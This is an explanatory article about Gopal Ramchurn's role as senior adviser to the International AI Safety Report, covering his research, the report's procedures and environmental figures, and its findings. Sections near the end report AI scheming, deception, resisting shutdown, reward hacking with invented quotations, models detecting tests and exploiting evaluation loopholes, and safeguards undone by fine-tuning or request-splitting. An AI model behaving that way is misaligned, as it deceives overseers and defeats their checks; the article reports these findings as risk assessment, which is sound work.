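# Gopal Ramchurn as senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report

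## What is the International AI Safety Report, and who is Gopal Ramchurn?

Gopal Ramchurn (in full, Sarvapali D. Ramchurn) is a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Southampton and a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report. The report is a recurring synthesis of research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), listed Ramchurn among 26 senior advisers, and the second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed him again. Senior advisers comment on drafts and guide the separate group that writes the report.

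### Where the report came from

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), thirty nations agreed there to develop an independent report on "frontier" AI, the most advanced systems of the day, and Britain, as the summit's host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it. The report's secretariat is based in what is now the AI Security Institute, the British body that tests advanced models, and the government has promised to keep providing the secretariat until the report has a long-term international host.

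The report's name changed three times. Ministers first announced it as a "State of the Science Report". The UK government renamed it the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety in a February 2024 press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. The interim edition rearranged the words in that title, and the first full edition adopted the present one in January 2025.

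The report was modelled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that sums up climate research for governments. The February 2024 release credited the IPCC, among others, as inspiration for the report's guiding principles, and the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* made the same comparison a year later. However, governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. For the AI report, governments and international organisations nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, but according to Bengio and colleagues, the panel gave only technical feedback and the writers had full discretion over the content.

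The first full edition of the report examined what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques exist to reduce them. It is meant for officials facing what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The report makes no policy recommendations, so an official considering whether to license AI developers will find relevant evidence but no advice on whether to do so.

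The report covers general-purpose AI, which Bengio and colleagues define as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts, such as producing text, images and audio. A program built only to route ambulances falls outside this definition, and much of Ramchurn's own research concerns purpose-built systems of roughly that kind.

The editions so far are:

- **17 May 2024:** the interim report, for the AI Seoul Summit.
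- **29 January 2025:** the first full report, for the AI Action Summit in Paris the following month.
- **October 2025:** the first Key Update, a shorter paper between editions, on advances in reasoning models. The date comes from a copy of the Wikipedia article *International AI Safety Report*.
- **25 November 2025:** the second Key Update, by Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), on technical safeguards and risk management; the date is from the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025).
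- **3 February 2026:** the second full report, which the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced shortly before the AI Impact Summit in India.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public announcement of a third edition or its contributors. On 1 July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That report is a separate document, though it is easy to mistake for a third edition.

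### Ramchurn's career and research

Ramchurn comes from Mauritius. In *Meet the Academic building trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a profile by the British innovation agency Connected Places Catapult, he recalled that his father took out a loan to buy him a computer, and that slow news of approaching cyclones made him wonder whether technology could predict them. *Gopal Ramchurn*, a short CV he wrote for a website where students question scientists, lists a degree in information systems engineering at Imperial College London (1998–2001) and then a doctorate in multi-agent systems at Southampton. He has worked there ever since.

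A multi-agent system is a collection of programs, robots or people that have to coordinate what they do, though each has its own information and often its own aims. This use of "agent" is older and broader than the one in current talk of AI agents, which usually means language models carrying out tasks. An early profile at The Conversation also lists crowdsourcing and smart grids among Ramchurn's interests, and mentions his part in ORCHID, a research programme on "human-agent collectives", which are teams of people and software in which control can pass from one to the other.

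*Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response* (2015), by Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues, is a good example of the work from those years. They built a program that tells rescuers where to go and with whom, then tested it on people running around outdoors. Each session put eight volunteers, mostly students, into a 400-metre-square area for half an hour with smartphones. A virtual radioactive cloud spread across the area, and only the commander at headquarters could see all of it. Each volunteer played a medic, soldier, firefighter or transporter, and every target needed a particular pair, such as a medic and a firefighter for an injured person or a soldier and a firefighter for fuel.

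Planning for such a team is hard because the number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of rescuers, and because nobody knows exactly where the cloud will drift. Ramchurn and colleagues described the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard way of writing down choices under uncertainty. It specifies the states the world can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. Solving the whole thing would take far too long, so the program works out only what to do next. It runs simulations to estimate a value v(C<sub>jk</sub>) for sending the k-th candidate team to task j, and then chooses the set of assignments with the highest total:

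maximise Σ x<sub>jk</sub> · v(C<sub>jk</sub>), where each x<sub>jk</sub> is 1 (send that team) or 0 (don't)

The program assigns at most one team to each task and puts each rescuer on at most one team at a time. A separate routine then plots each person's route around the radiation. If a rescuer taps "reject", the program rules out every team that would put that person on that task and recalculates.

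The volunteers rescued 8 targets in the session without the program, and 12 and 11 in the two sessions with it. The paper gives the number of targets available as 16 in one place and 20 in another. The volunteers' average "health", a score that fell with radiation exposure, was 40 without the program and 91 and 72 with it. They turned down 11 assignments, all of which would have broken up an existing pair or sent someone to join a distant partner. The average distance between proposed teammates was 12 metres for accepted assignments and 86 metres for rejected ones.

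The program also changed the commander's job. Without it, the commander sent 43 task instructions, and only two led to a completed rescue. With it, most of the commanders' messages directed people away from radiation, though they occasionally intervened in assignments. Once, the program underestimated how fast people run and calculated that the cloud would cover a target before anyone could reach it. The commander sent the rescuers anyway, and they reached the target.

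Three sessions, only one of them without the program, are too few to show how much such a tool would help in a real emergency, and Ramchurn and colleagues said they were seeking insight rather than statistical significance. Their findings about refusals and overrides are probably more durable. They recommended that people be able to take control easily and that the software clearly show them the downsides of their corrections, since too many refusals can leave it with no workable plan.

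He is still working on the same sort of question. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), which Ramchurn co-wrote, reports a study in which 34 people watched seven-second clips of simulated drone swarms. One drone vanished in each clip, and viewers had to name its colour and rate their mental workload. Compared with a swarm that had been the same size all along, reported workload tended to stay higher after a swarm shrank slightly and to be the same or lower after it grew slightly. The difference disappeared when the size changed a lot in either direction. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that the task is artificial, since software could often flag a lost drone by itself, but it addresses a real concern that a person supervising machines may have too much to watch.

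Ramchurn also directed the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, the centre of a £33 million publicly funded programme, according to AI Standards Hub's *Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn*. The AXA Research Fund's *Paving the way for the development of responsible AI* announced a €250,000 grant to him for work on how AI can be responsible and accountable. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn FIET* lists him as co-director of a maritime research centre that Southampton runs with Shell, and as joint chief executive of Empati, a start-up working on green hydrogen technologies. Connected Places Catapult describes Empati's business as real-time carbon accounting, which tracks emissions across electricity generation, the grid and consumption.

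### Responsible AI UK

The 2026 edition lists Ramchurn's affiliation as Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), the research network he has led since 2023. The University of Southampton's *UK to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment* (2023) announced the network that June. The £31 million came from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, which later committed another £4 million. UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* describes a four-year programme funded by the Technology Missions Fund and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. RAi UK's funding is therefore public, but it comes from a different part of the British state than the one that hosts the report's secretariat.

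RAi UK passes much of this money on to other universities. Its three largest "keystone" projects, on health and social care, law enforcement and financial services, share £10.5 million, according to a press release distributed by Public (2024). Nearly £3.5 million of that goes to PROBabLE Futures, which studies how police and courts use AI systems that output probabilities, such as facial recognition. RAi UK also lists work on letting people without technical training audit AI systems for harm, on the limits of large language models in medicine, on software that writes up clinical conversations in the National Health Service, and on teaching Scottish schoolchildren about generative AI.

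### "Responsible AI" and "AI safety"

Neither phrase has a single agreed meaning, and the two research communities overlap. RAi UK uses "responsible AI" to cover how people should design, evaluate, regulate and operate AI systems, and most of its projects start from a particular setting, such as policing. Marion Oswald, who leads PROBabLE Futures, said in the 2024 press release that a policing tool takes its inputs from one part of the law enforcement system and its outputs change lives in another. Researchers on that problem, where the underlying model may be quite ordinary, want to know how reliable a match is, what an officer does with it, and who is responsible for a wrongful arrest.

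The International AI Safety Report's approach to AI safety starts from the model's capabilities. It considers the harm general-purpose AI could cause through malicious use, malfunction, or its spread through society. This includes loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is difficult. Many of these risks arise wherever the model is used. Some of the harms are already documented. Others are uncertain but would be severe, and there may not yet be a real-world setting, such as a hospital or police force, in which to study them.

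However, the report now overlaps less with Ramchurn's field than it did when he first became an adviser. The interim edition and the first full report both covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, any of which could fit in RAi UK's portfolio. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the focus to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left the wider concerns to other assessments, including the UN panel's.

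The two fields still overlap. The 2026 edition has sections on unreliable systems, jobs and human autonomy, and a language model that gives a doctor false information is a problem for both fields. Both also deal with human oversight, although letting a rescuer reject an assignment on a phone is much easier than keeping control of a highly capable general-purpose system. RAi UK has also taken up the report's subject, publishing a blog post on the assessment of frontier AI in September 2026 with Ramchurn among the contributors.

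## What does a senior adviser do, and what is known of Ramchurn's part?

Senior advisers help the writers of the International AI Safety Report but have no final say over the text. The role comes from a short set of "principles and procedures", the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), published on 1 February 2024, three and a half months before the interim edition. Ramchurn has been an adviser for every edition since. Only one public statement, a single sentence from the organisation he runs, seems to describe what he concentrated on.

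### The rules

The Chair appoints both the people who draft the report and the senior advisers. Paragraph 19 of the rules contains the advisers' whole job description, in two sentences. Their purpose is "to provide direction, advice, and support to the writing group", and the Chair must choose them in line with the rules' general principles, which include a breadth of views. The paragraph does not set a term of office or a minimum number of meetings, divide subjects among the advisers, or specify whether they have to read drafts.

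Under paragraph 20, the writers and advisers share credit as contributors, and their names are public. Bibliographies have listed these contributors as authors. The Social Science Research Council's entry for the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* includes "Ramchurn, Gopal" among 96 authors, along with the whole Expert Advisory Panel. His place on that list does not mean he wrote a chapter, because the rules assign the drafting to the writing group.

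The Panel has a more detailed procedure. It advises the Chair and meets at least twice during the preparation of a report to give feedback on drafts. The secretariat collects its comments and coordinates the edits. If the members cannot agree, the Chair decides. The Panel then sees a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees can have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Senior advisers have no such right. This is presumably deliberate, because the Panel represents governments that backed the report without controlling its wording, whereas the Chair picks the advisers himself. An adviser who thought a draft understated AI's water use, for example, could argue with the writers, but would have no further recourse under the rules if they weren't persuaded. The report might still include the objection without naming the adviser, because another principle requires it to acknowledge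 where experts disagree and why.

The Chair makes the final decisions on the report's scope, writers and content, including its wording. Bengio's interim edition describes this slightly differently, saying that the independent experts who wrote it "collectively" had full discretion. If the Chair and a writer disagreed, the Chair would prevail under the rules.

Strictly speaking, these procedures no longer apply. They cover only the two versions of the first report (the interim edition and the January 2025 edition), and the document calls for a review before any further reports. The government's online notice about the *International AI Safety Report* records one change between February 2024 and July 2025, an updated list of Panel members. No revision of the rules appears to have been published, so it is unclear whether the 2026 edition followed the old rules or unpublished new ones.

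In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the review process in more detail than the rules do. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society for review. The writers and the Chair considered the comments and used them "where appropriate". In this process the advisers join once a full draft exists, whereas the word "direction" in the 2024 rules suggests that they help to shape a report from the start. They may well have had informal contact with the writers before the full draft.

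### How advice changed the drafts

*Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the UK government's press release for the interim edition, quotes Yejin Choi, a computer scientist in the writing group, as saying that a diverse group of senior advisers had vetted the report. Seven of the 26 advisers also supplied comments for the release, but Ramchurn did not. None of the seven mentioned anything they had changed in the report, though a launch-day press release was unlikely to include complaints about the process.

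Panel members have given more specific accounts. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, told Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025) that Irish experts had pressed for the report to cover AI's effect on fundamental human rights. He said Ireland objected to earlier drafts on this point and the team in Britain dealt with it in later versions. Yi Zeng, the Chinese nominee, said in the government's release that the interim edition had incorporated his major suggestions "at different levels". So comments could change the text, at least when they came from a government's nominee. Senior advisers may have had as much influence or more, but nobody seems to have published a comparable example from one of them.

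Some senior advisers may also have helped write the *International AI Safety Report*. Seoighe said that Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, had joined the "core writing group", but the report lists her as a senior adviser. He may have been speaking loosely, or she may have drafted some text.

Writers are easier to connect with particular passages than senior advisers are. Ali, in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, reported that Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student and a member of the writing group, led a section on open models. Two senior advisers from Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Edward Felten, appear in the same article only as contributors. Drafts and comments might show who contributed what, but at least part of the review was private. AI Forum New Zealand, one of the outside bodies that commented on the first full report, set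 up a special sub-committee to do so because of the report's "confidential nature".

### Ramchurn's entry in each edition

Ramchurn appears in all three editions and in both Key Updates.

| Publication | Name | Affiliation | Senior advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Gopal Ramchurn | RAI UK / UKRI TAS Hub / University of Southampton | 26 |
| First full report, January 2025 | Gopal Ramchurn | Responsible AI UK | 32 |
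| First Key Update, October 2025 | Sarvapali D. (Gopal) Ramchurn | Responsible AI UK | 23 |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Sarvapali D. (Gopal) Ramchurn | Responsible AI UK | 23 |
| Second full report, February 2026 | Sarvapali D. (Gopal) Ramchurn | Responsible AI UK | 24 |

"TAS Hub" is the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub. Ramchurn was still a professor at Southampton when the first full report came out, so the shorter affiliation does not mean that he had left.

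Seven people joined the group for the January 2025 report, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Nine had left by that October, and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University joined for the 2026 edition. Ramchurn is one of 16 people on all five lists. The Chair evidently chose to keep him, although the lists include no reasons for anyone's staying or leaving.

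*The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) described the first 26 senior advisers as having "a wide diversity of views and backgrounds". The advisers include Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about AI hype and AI's risks, and Stuart Russell, who argues that developers should build safety into AI from the start.

The interim edition carries a disclaimer that the report does not represent the views of the Chair, the supporting governments, or "any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups". The contributors also state that they continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major. Ramchurn's listing therefore does not show whether he agrees with any particular finding. For some advisers, a listing does not establish that they saw the finished text. The interim edition lists Paul Christiano and Pascale Fung with notes that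 they contributed before taking jobs at the US AI Safety Institute and Meta, respectively. Ramchurn's entries have no such note.

Since the second Key Update, the disclaimer has said only that the text "does not necessarily represent" those people's views. This is probably more accurate than the original wording, which, read literally, meant that the report did not represent even the views of the Chair who had approved it.

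### "AI sustainability"

The only specific account of his role is in RAi UK's annual report (2025). In a table of the network's contributions to policy consultations, RAi UK states that Ramchurn served as a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report "with the core focus on AI Sustainability". The entry does not define the phrase or mention any draft, meeting or passage. RAi UK is his own organisation, so it is well placed to know what he did but also has an interest in presenting his part as substantial. The statement most likely concerns the edition published in January 2025, because the annual report covers 2024–25 and refers to that edition elsewhere.

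"Sustainability" here probably means AI's use of energy, water and materials. That would fit his other work, including his carbon-accounting start-up and his part in a report on environmentally sustainable AI. According to the University of Southampton's *Southampton expert joins calls to make tech firms report true environmental costs* (2025), he sat on the working group behind that report at the National Engineering Policy Centre, a partnership led by the Royal Academy of Engineering. The report came out in early February 2025, days after the first full safety report. It called for mandatory reporting by data centres and environmental requirements on them, among other steps. Ramchurn said that the resources data centres consume could not be managed without being measured, and that reliable data on them was not available.

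The engineers' report made recommendations to government, which the International AI Safety Report does not do, so those proposals cannot be taken as his advice to Bengio's team. No public record appears to link any passage of the safety report to him. Emma Strubell of Carnegie Mellon University, who is well known for research on the energy used to train language models, also joined the writing group for the January 2025 edition. She would be at least as plausible a source as Ramchurn for the environmental section, which grew considerably in that edition, but the list of contributors does not match people to sections.

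### Energy and carbon

The interim edition's section on the environment was short. Its writers put data centres, servers and data networks at 1% to 1.5% of world electricity demand and estimated that AI accounted for well under half of what data centres used. They also worked out the energy needed for one very large training run, the process that produces a model:

energy = (total operations ÷ operations per second per chip) × power per chip

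The largest training runs of 2023 took about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The writers estimated that such a run would use about 40 gigawatt-hours (GWh) on Nvidia H100 chips drawing 1,400 watts each, including cooling. This implies that each chip performs roughly 490 trillion operations per second. They then assumed that energy use would triple every year. By 2030 it would have grown almost 2,200-fold, to about 90 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a thousand GWh) for a single run, over half of what all US data centres used in 2022.

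The tripling fits the section's other numbers. Computing power for training was growing about fourfold a year while energy efficiency improved by 26% a year, and 4 ÷ 1.26 is a little over 3. But seven years is a long time to extend this trend. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 gives a good counterexample. Internet traffic grew more than tenfold between 2010 and 2020, but data centres' electricity use rose only 6% because the equipment became much more efficient.

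For that edition, the writers also estimated AI's share of greenhouse gas emissions. Data centres and data networks produced about 1% of the world's energy-related emissions, or 0.6% of all emissions, and AI used 10% to 28% of data centres' energy. Multiplying these gives:

- 1% × 10–28% = 0.1–0.28% of energy-related emissions
- 0.6% × 10–28% = 0.06–0.17% of all emissions

This method is rough because the emissions figures include data networks, while AI's share is for data centres alone. Multiplying them assumes that AI accounts for the same share of data networks as of data centres. It also assumes that AI's electricity is no more carbon-intensive than the average for data centres, and the writers cautioned that the true percentages depend on the energy source. In the United States, data centres used electricity that was almost 50% more carbon-intensive than the national average.

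Training AI models may take less energy than running them, though the energy used in training is better measured. Meta estimated that training its four Llama 3 models caused emissions equivalent to 11,380 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as 2,708 petrol cars produce in a year. Google estimated about 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma 2 models. Most developers do not disclose how much energy their models use in everyday service, but Google and Meta reported in 2022 that using models accounted for 60% to 70% of the energy for their AI work.

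Forecasts of data centres' electricity demand varied widely. Some sources expected it to rise from 460 TWh in 2022 to more than 1,000 TWh in 2026, and projections for the United States alone in 2030 ranged from 270 to 930 TWh. The International Energy Agency expected data centres to cause less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand between 2023 and 2030. But the load is very concentrated, and data centres used over 20% of Ireland's electricity in 2023.

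All these figures date from late 2024 or earlier and are a poor guide to AI's consumption in December 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres by the time of the second full report.

### Water

Data centres consume water mainly because evaporation is an effective way to cool computers. Power stations evaporate water too, and chip factories need large amounts of it. A site can withdraw much more water than it consumes, since some of the water is returned. Intel's Ocotillo plant in Arizona withdrew 10,561 million litres in 2023 and consumed 1,896 million.

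For AI as a whole, the interim edition cited predictions of "billions of cubic metres" a year by 2027, and the January 2025 edition gave "trillions of litres". These are similar amounts, because a cubic metre is a thousand litres. In both editions the writers noted that researchers still dispute how to measure AI's water use.

### The proposed remedies

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report found "no silver bullet" among the possible remedies. Wind and solar power cut emissions, but without better storage and transmission they cannot supply a data centre around the clock. Nuclear power can, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google all signed nuclear deals in 2024, though US regulators rejected a request to increase the supply to Amazon's site. Small modular reactors, the type Google chose, may produce 2 to 30 times as much waste per unit of energy as large ones.

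Pausing work when electricity demand peaks could reduce emissions by nearly 30% in some regions. This suits training better than everyday use, because chatbot users want immediate answers. Companies can also buy carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere, but it is hard to verify that those cuts would not have happened anyway.

Better efficiency helps less than one might expect, because cheaper computing encourages people to use more of it. Economists call this a rebound effect. Google's total emissions rose 13% in 2023, to 14.3 million tonnes, and the company attributed the increase to data centres' energy use as it put AI into more products.

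Cutting either carbon emissions or water use can increase the other. Nuclear plants need more cooling water than gas plants. Dry cooling saves water but makes a power station less efficient, and purifying water for reuse takes energy. An official who set a target for only one could make the other worse.

The writers stressed the lack of data more than any other gap. Companies did not have to report how much energy they used for training and how much for running models, or separate general-purpose AI from other computing. Ramchurn made much the same complaint about data centres that February, but this is weak evidence of his influence because the complaint is common among researchers on the subject.

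### The 2026 edition

The 2026 report has a narrower scope and no longer includes the environmental section. In its executive summary, Bengio and colleagues mention energy only as a bottleneck that could slow AI's progress. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI includes environmental implications in one of its seven domains.

Ramchurn remained a senior adviser for an edition that no longer covered the subject RAi UK had called his core focus. He may have turned to risks closer to his research, such as the loss of human autonomy, or reviewed the draft as a whole. Neither he nor RAi UK appears to have described his work on that edition.

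## What did the report conclude?

The first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, concluded that general-purpose AI was improving quickly, though experts disagreed about how long that would last. It also concluded that these systems were already causing some harms and that evidence of more serious risks was emerging. Developers had useful ways to reduce those risks, but none that could guarantee safety. The 2026 edition kept these conclusions and updated much of the evidence for them.

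### What general-purpose AI can do

The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* relied heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. One, GPQA Diamond, consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. People without a doctorate in the relevant field do badly on it even with internet access. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 33% in June 2023, slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o reached 49% in May 2024, and o1-preview reached 70% that September, about the same as experts with a PhD in the subject.

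Part of o1's improvement came from using more computing power on each question. Before answering, the model writes out a long "chain of thought" that breaks the problem into steps. Two studies found that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used this way, so each doubling adds about the same amount to the score. The gains are fairly predictable, but each one takes more computing power than the last.

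The same models made mistakes that few people would. Adding an irrelevant sentence to primary-school maths problems cut o1-preview's accuracy by 17.5%. Long tasks were a particular weakness. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, it should finish a 50-step problem about 60% of the time (0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.6). Two studies found that errors in real systems grew faster than this. Most experts agreed that AI could not yet carry out a multi-day project alone or consistently avoid false statements.

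The International AI Safety Report concluded that AI progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. If computing power for training kept growing about fourfold a year, some models would use roughly 100 times as much by the end of 2026 as the largest models of 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. Experts disagreed about whether this would overcome the models' remaining weaknesses.

After work on the main text ended on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a Chair's note saying that o3 had done much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. On one of these, it achieved a result that many experts, including him, had thought out of reach. He advised readers to bear this in mind when reading the risk assessments, but added that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how o3 would perform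 on real work.

### Three groups of risk

The International AI Safety Report sorted risks by how the harm comes about. Malicious use is when someone sets out to cause harm with AI. Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intended. Systemic risks come from wide use of AI across society, and in the January 2025 edition they included the environmental effects described above.

To carry out a biological attack, an attacker has to make a plan, obtain materials, produce and test a pathogen or toxin, make enough of it, and release it. The report found that AI had made its greatest measurable progress in planning. In OpenAI's own tests, evaluators preferred o1's plans to those of experts with a PhD 72% of the time, and the company raised its assessment of the model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". But even with a good plan, producing and spreading these agents is difficult, and some state programmes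 have failed at it. OpenAI had also not tested whether o1 helped novices. Better evidence is hard to get because governments classify much of the relevant research, and laws and treaties restrict realistic experiments.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes false information among AI malfunctions and gives the example of a system that cited nonexistent reduced fares for bereaved passengers. Such a system can cause harm without being attacked, if a traveller believes the answer and buys a ticket. Giving a model access to a database of facts makes these errors less common, but no known method eliminates them.

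The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counted AI's effect on jobs among the systemic risks. Four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Whether AI reduces employment depends largely on demand. If it lets each worker produce 25% more and customers want no more than before, the employer needs only 80% of the staff (1 ÷ 1.25), but if lower prices lead customers to buy 25% more, everyone keeps their job. The report included an estimate that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies, counting both workers it makes more productive and workers it replaces. Some economists thought widespread automation and falling wages were possible within ten years, while others expected no such sudden change.

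### Loss of control

The most disputed risk in the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* is loss of control, a hypothetical malfunction that leaves people with no clear way to regain control of AI systems. This could happen passively, if people let AI systems make decisions that are too fast or complex to check, or if they stop checking. Most research concerns active loss of control, in which a system hides what it is doing or resists shutdown.

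The first of two requirements for active loss of control is that AI systems have capabilities that let them undermine human control. Researchers have proposed several, including deception, hacking, self-copying and the ability to recognise a test. Nobody knows which combination would be enough, and it depends on what the system has access to and how well people supervise it. An organisation that tested o1 for OpenAI reported that the model had the basic abilities for simple "scheming", which here means pursuing a goal by evading oversight.

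Second, a system would have to use those capabilities against its overseers. Somebody might instruct it to, or it might be "misaligned", meaning that it tends to act against the intentions of its developers and users. The writers discussed two main causes of misalignment:

- **Goal misspecification:** the training rewards the wrong thing. In one study, people with little time rated a system's summaries of texts. The system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less true, some with invented quotations.
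- **Goal misgeneralisation:** the training rewards the right thing, but the system learns the wrong lesson. Researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin had always been in the same place, and when they moved it, the program ignored it and went to the old location.

A more capable system could misgeneralise in a way that is harder to notice. The International AI Safety Report compared this to a dog that learns to stay off the sofa only when its owner is home. If a system can tell when people are watching, good behaviour in tests may reveal little about how it will behave elsewhere. In January 2025 there was little evidence about how likely this was in practice.

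There is also a mathematical argument for concern. Most goals are harder to achieve if somebody can interfere, so a capable system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid interference. Even a machine whose only goal was to fetch coffee would fail if someone switched it off. However, some of the key models falsely assume that every way of generalising from training is equally likely. They also rely on AI systems having "goals", which researchers cannot yet observe directly in general-purpose models.

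Experts broadly agreed that the AI systems of the time could not cause loss of control. Some thought loss of control was implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it serious enough to prepare for. The International AI Safety Report concluded that AI was unlikely to develop the necessary capabilities within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case the possibility could not be ruled out. Experts also disagreed about whether misalignment would become easier or harder to fix as systems improved, and the evidence was mixed.

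Experts also disagreed about how much damage a loss of control would cause. Some took the possibility of human extinction seriously. But loss of control need not be catastrophic. Computer viruses, for example, have long spread in ways that are almost impossible to reverse without destroying the internet.

### The evidence dilemma

Loss of control is a good example of the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for proof that may come too late.

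The dilemma is worst when a risk grows suddenly. For example, cheating with AI in schools and universities went from negligible to widespread within a year, but teachers could at least respond after the fact. For loss of control, the *International AI Safety Report* warned that harm might follow the first clear evidence too quickly for the necessary technical work to be finished.

The International AI Safety Report described two approaches that may help. Developers or governments can decide in advance which test results will trigger which precautions, so that they don't have to take the precautions until there is some sign of danger. Alternatively, developers can be required to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. Both approaches depend on tests that reliably detect dangerous behaviour, and these do not yet exist for many of the risks.

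### Why safeguards were useful but not sufficient

Safeguards work to some extent. One method is adversarial training, in which developers collect inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to handle them properly. By January 2025 the leading models resisted most of the older tricks for getting round their restrictions. Some safeguards operate outside the model. Companies that sell synthetic DNA often screen orders for dangerous sequences, and a study found that some screening software missed many harmful designs made with AI tools. After an update, the software caught about 97% of them.

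But attackers still had the advantage. Users found ways around o1's restrictions within days of its release. Researchers undid the safeguards on the older GPT-3.5 by training it on just ten harmful examples. This suggests that safety training often suppresses a harmful ability without removing it.

More fundamentally, developers do not understand how their models work internally. Engineers can explain what each part of a conventional program does, but a general-purpose model acquires its abilities as training automatically adjusts billions of numbers. Testing is therefore a series of spot checks, and a model may pass every test and still fail in a language or situation that nobody tried. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* found no method that could provide the numerical risk estimates or guarantees expected in other safety-critical fields.

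The International AI Safety Report concluded that combining several imperfect safeguards, such as automated monitoring and human review, is useful. But this adds cost and delay, and companies competing to release the best model have an incentive to skimp on safety. Companies also know much more about their models than regulators or outside researchers do.

### What changed between editions

Bengio and the other contributors to the interim edition of May 2024 reached no firm conclusions on several of the most serious risks. They found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cyberattacks, and no strong evidence that it made biological weapons easier to obtain than the internet already did. Bengio acknowledged that they had been short of time. They had excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest, but he invited companies to submit evidence for the next edition.

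According to the January 2025 report, o1 found 79% of software vulnerabilities without help on tasks from a US government cybersecurity competition, compared with 21% for GPT-4o. But in another set of tests, no model working without guidance could solve hacking challenges that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. The report also added a full section on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Outside researchers can study these models and find their flaws, but the developer cannot recall them if they prove dangerous.

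In the February 2026 edition, which covers evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems had become more capable. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. More of the improvement now came from techniques applied after initial training. Performance remained uneven, and systems still had trouble with tasks such as counting the objects in a picture.

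The evidence on risks changed in different ways:

- **Biological weapons:** concern increased. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic lacked definitive evidence that their models had crossed a danger threshold but could not rule it out. In one study, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Studies of whether AI helps people carry out such work in practice had mixed results.
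- **Cyberattacks:** there was more evidence of real use. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It remained uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.
- **Jobs:** the early data were less alarming than some forecasts. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, although other research found falling employment among younger workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.
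- **Human autonomy:** this became a separate section. In one study, clinicians who had used AI to help detect tumours for several months became about 6% worse at finding them without it.

Safeguards had also improved, making it harder to get harmful answers from a model, though users sometimes succeeded by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, and a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law.

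However, testing had become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues reported that models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. This makes the evidence dilemma harder to resolve, because a precaution that depends on a worrying test result will not help if the model behaves differently during the test.

### A criticism of the report's tone and scope

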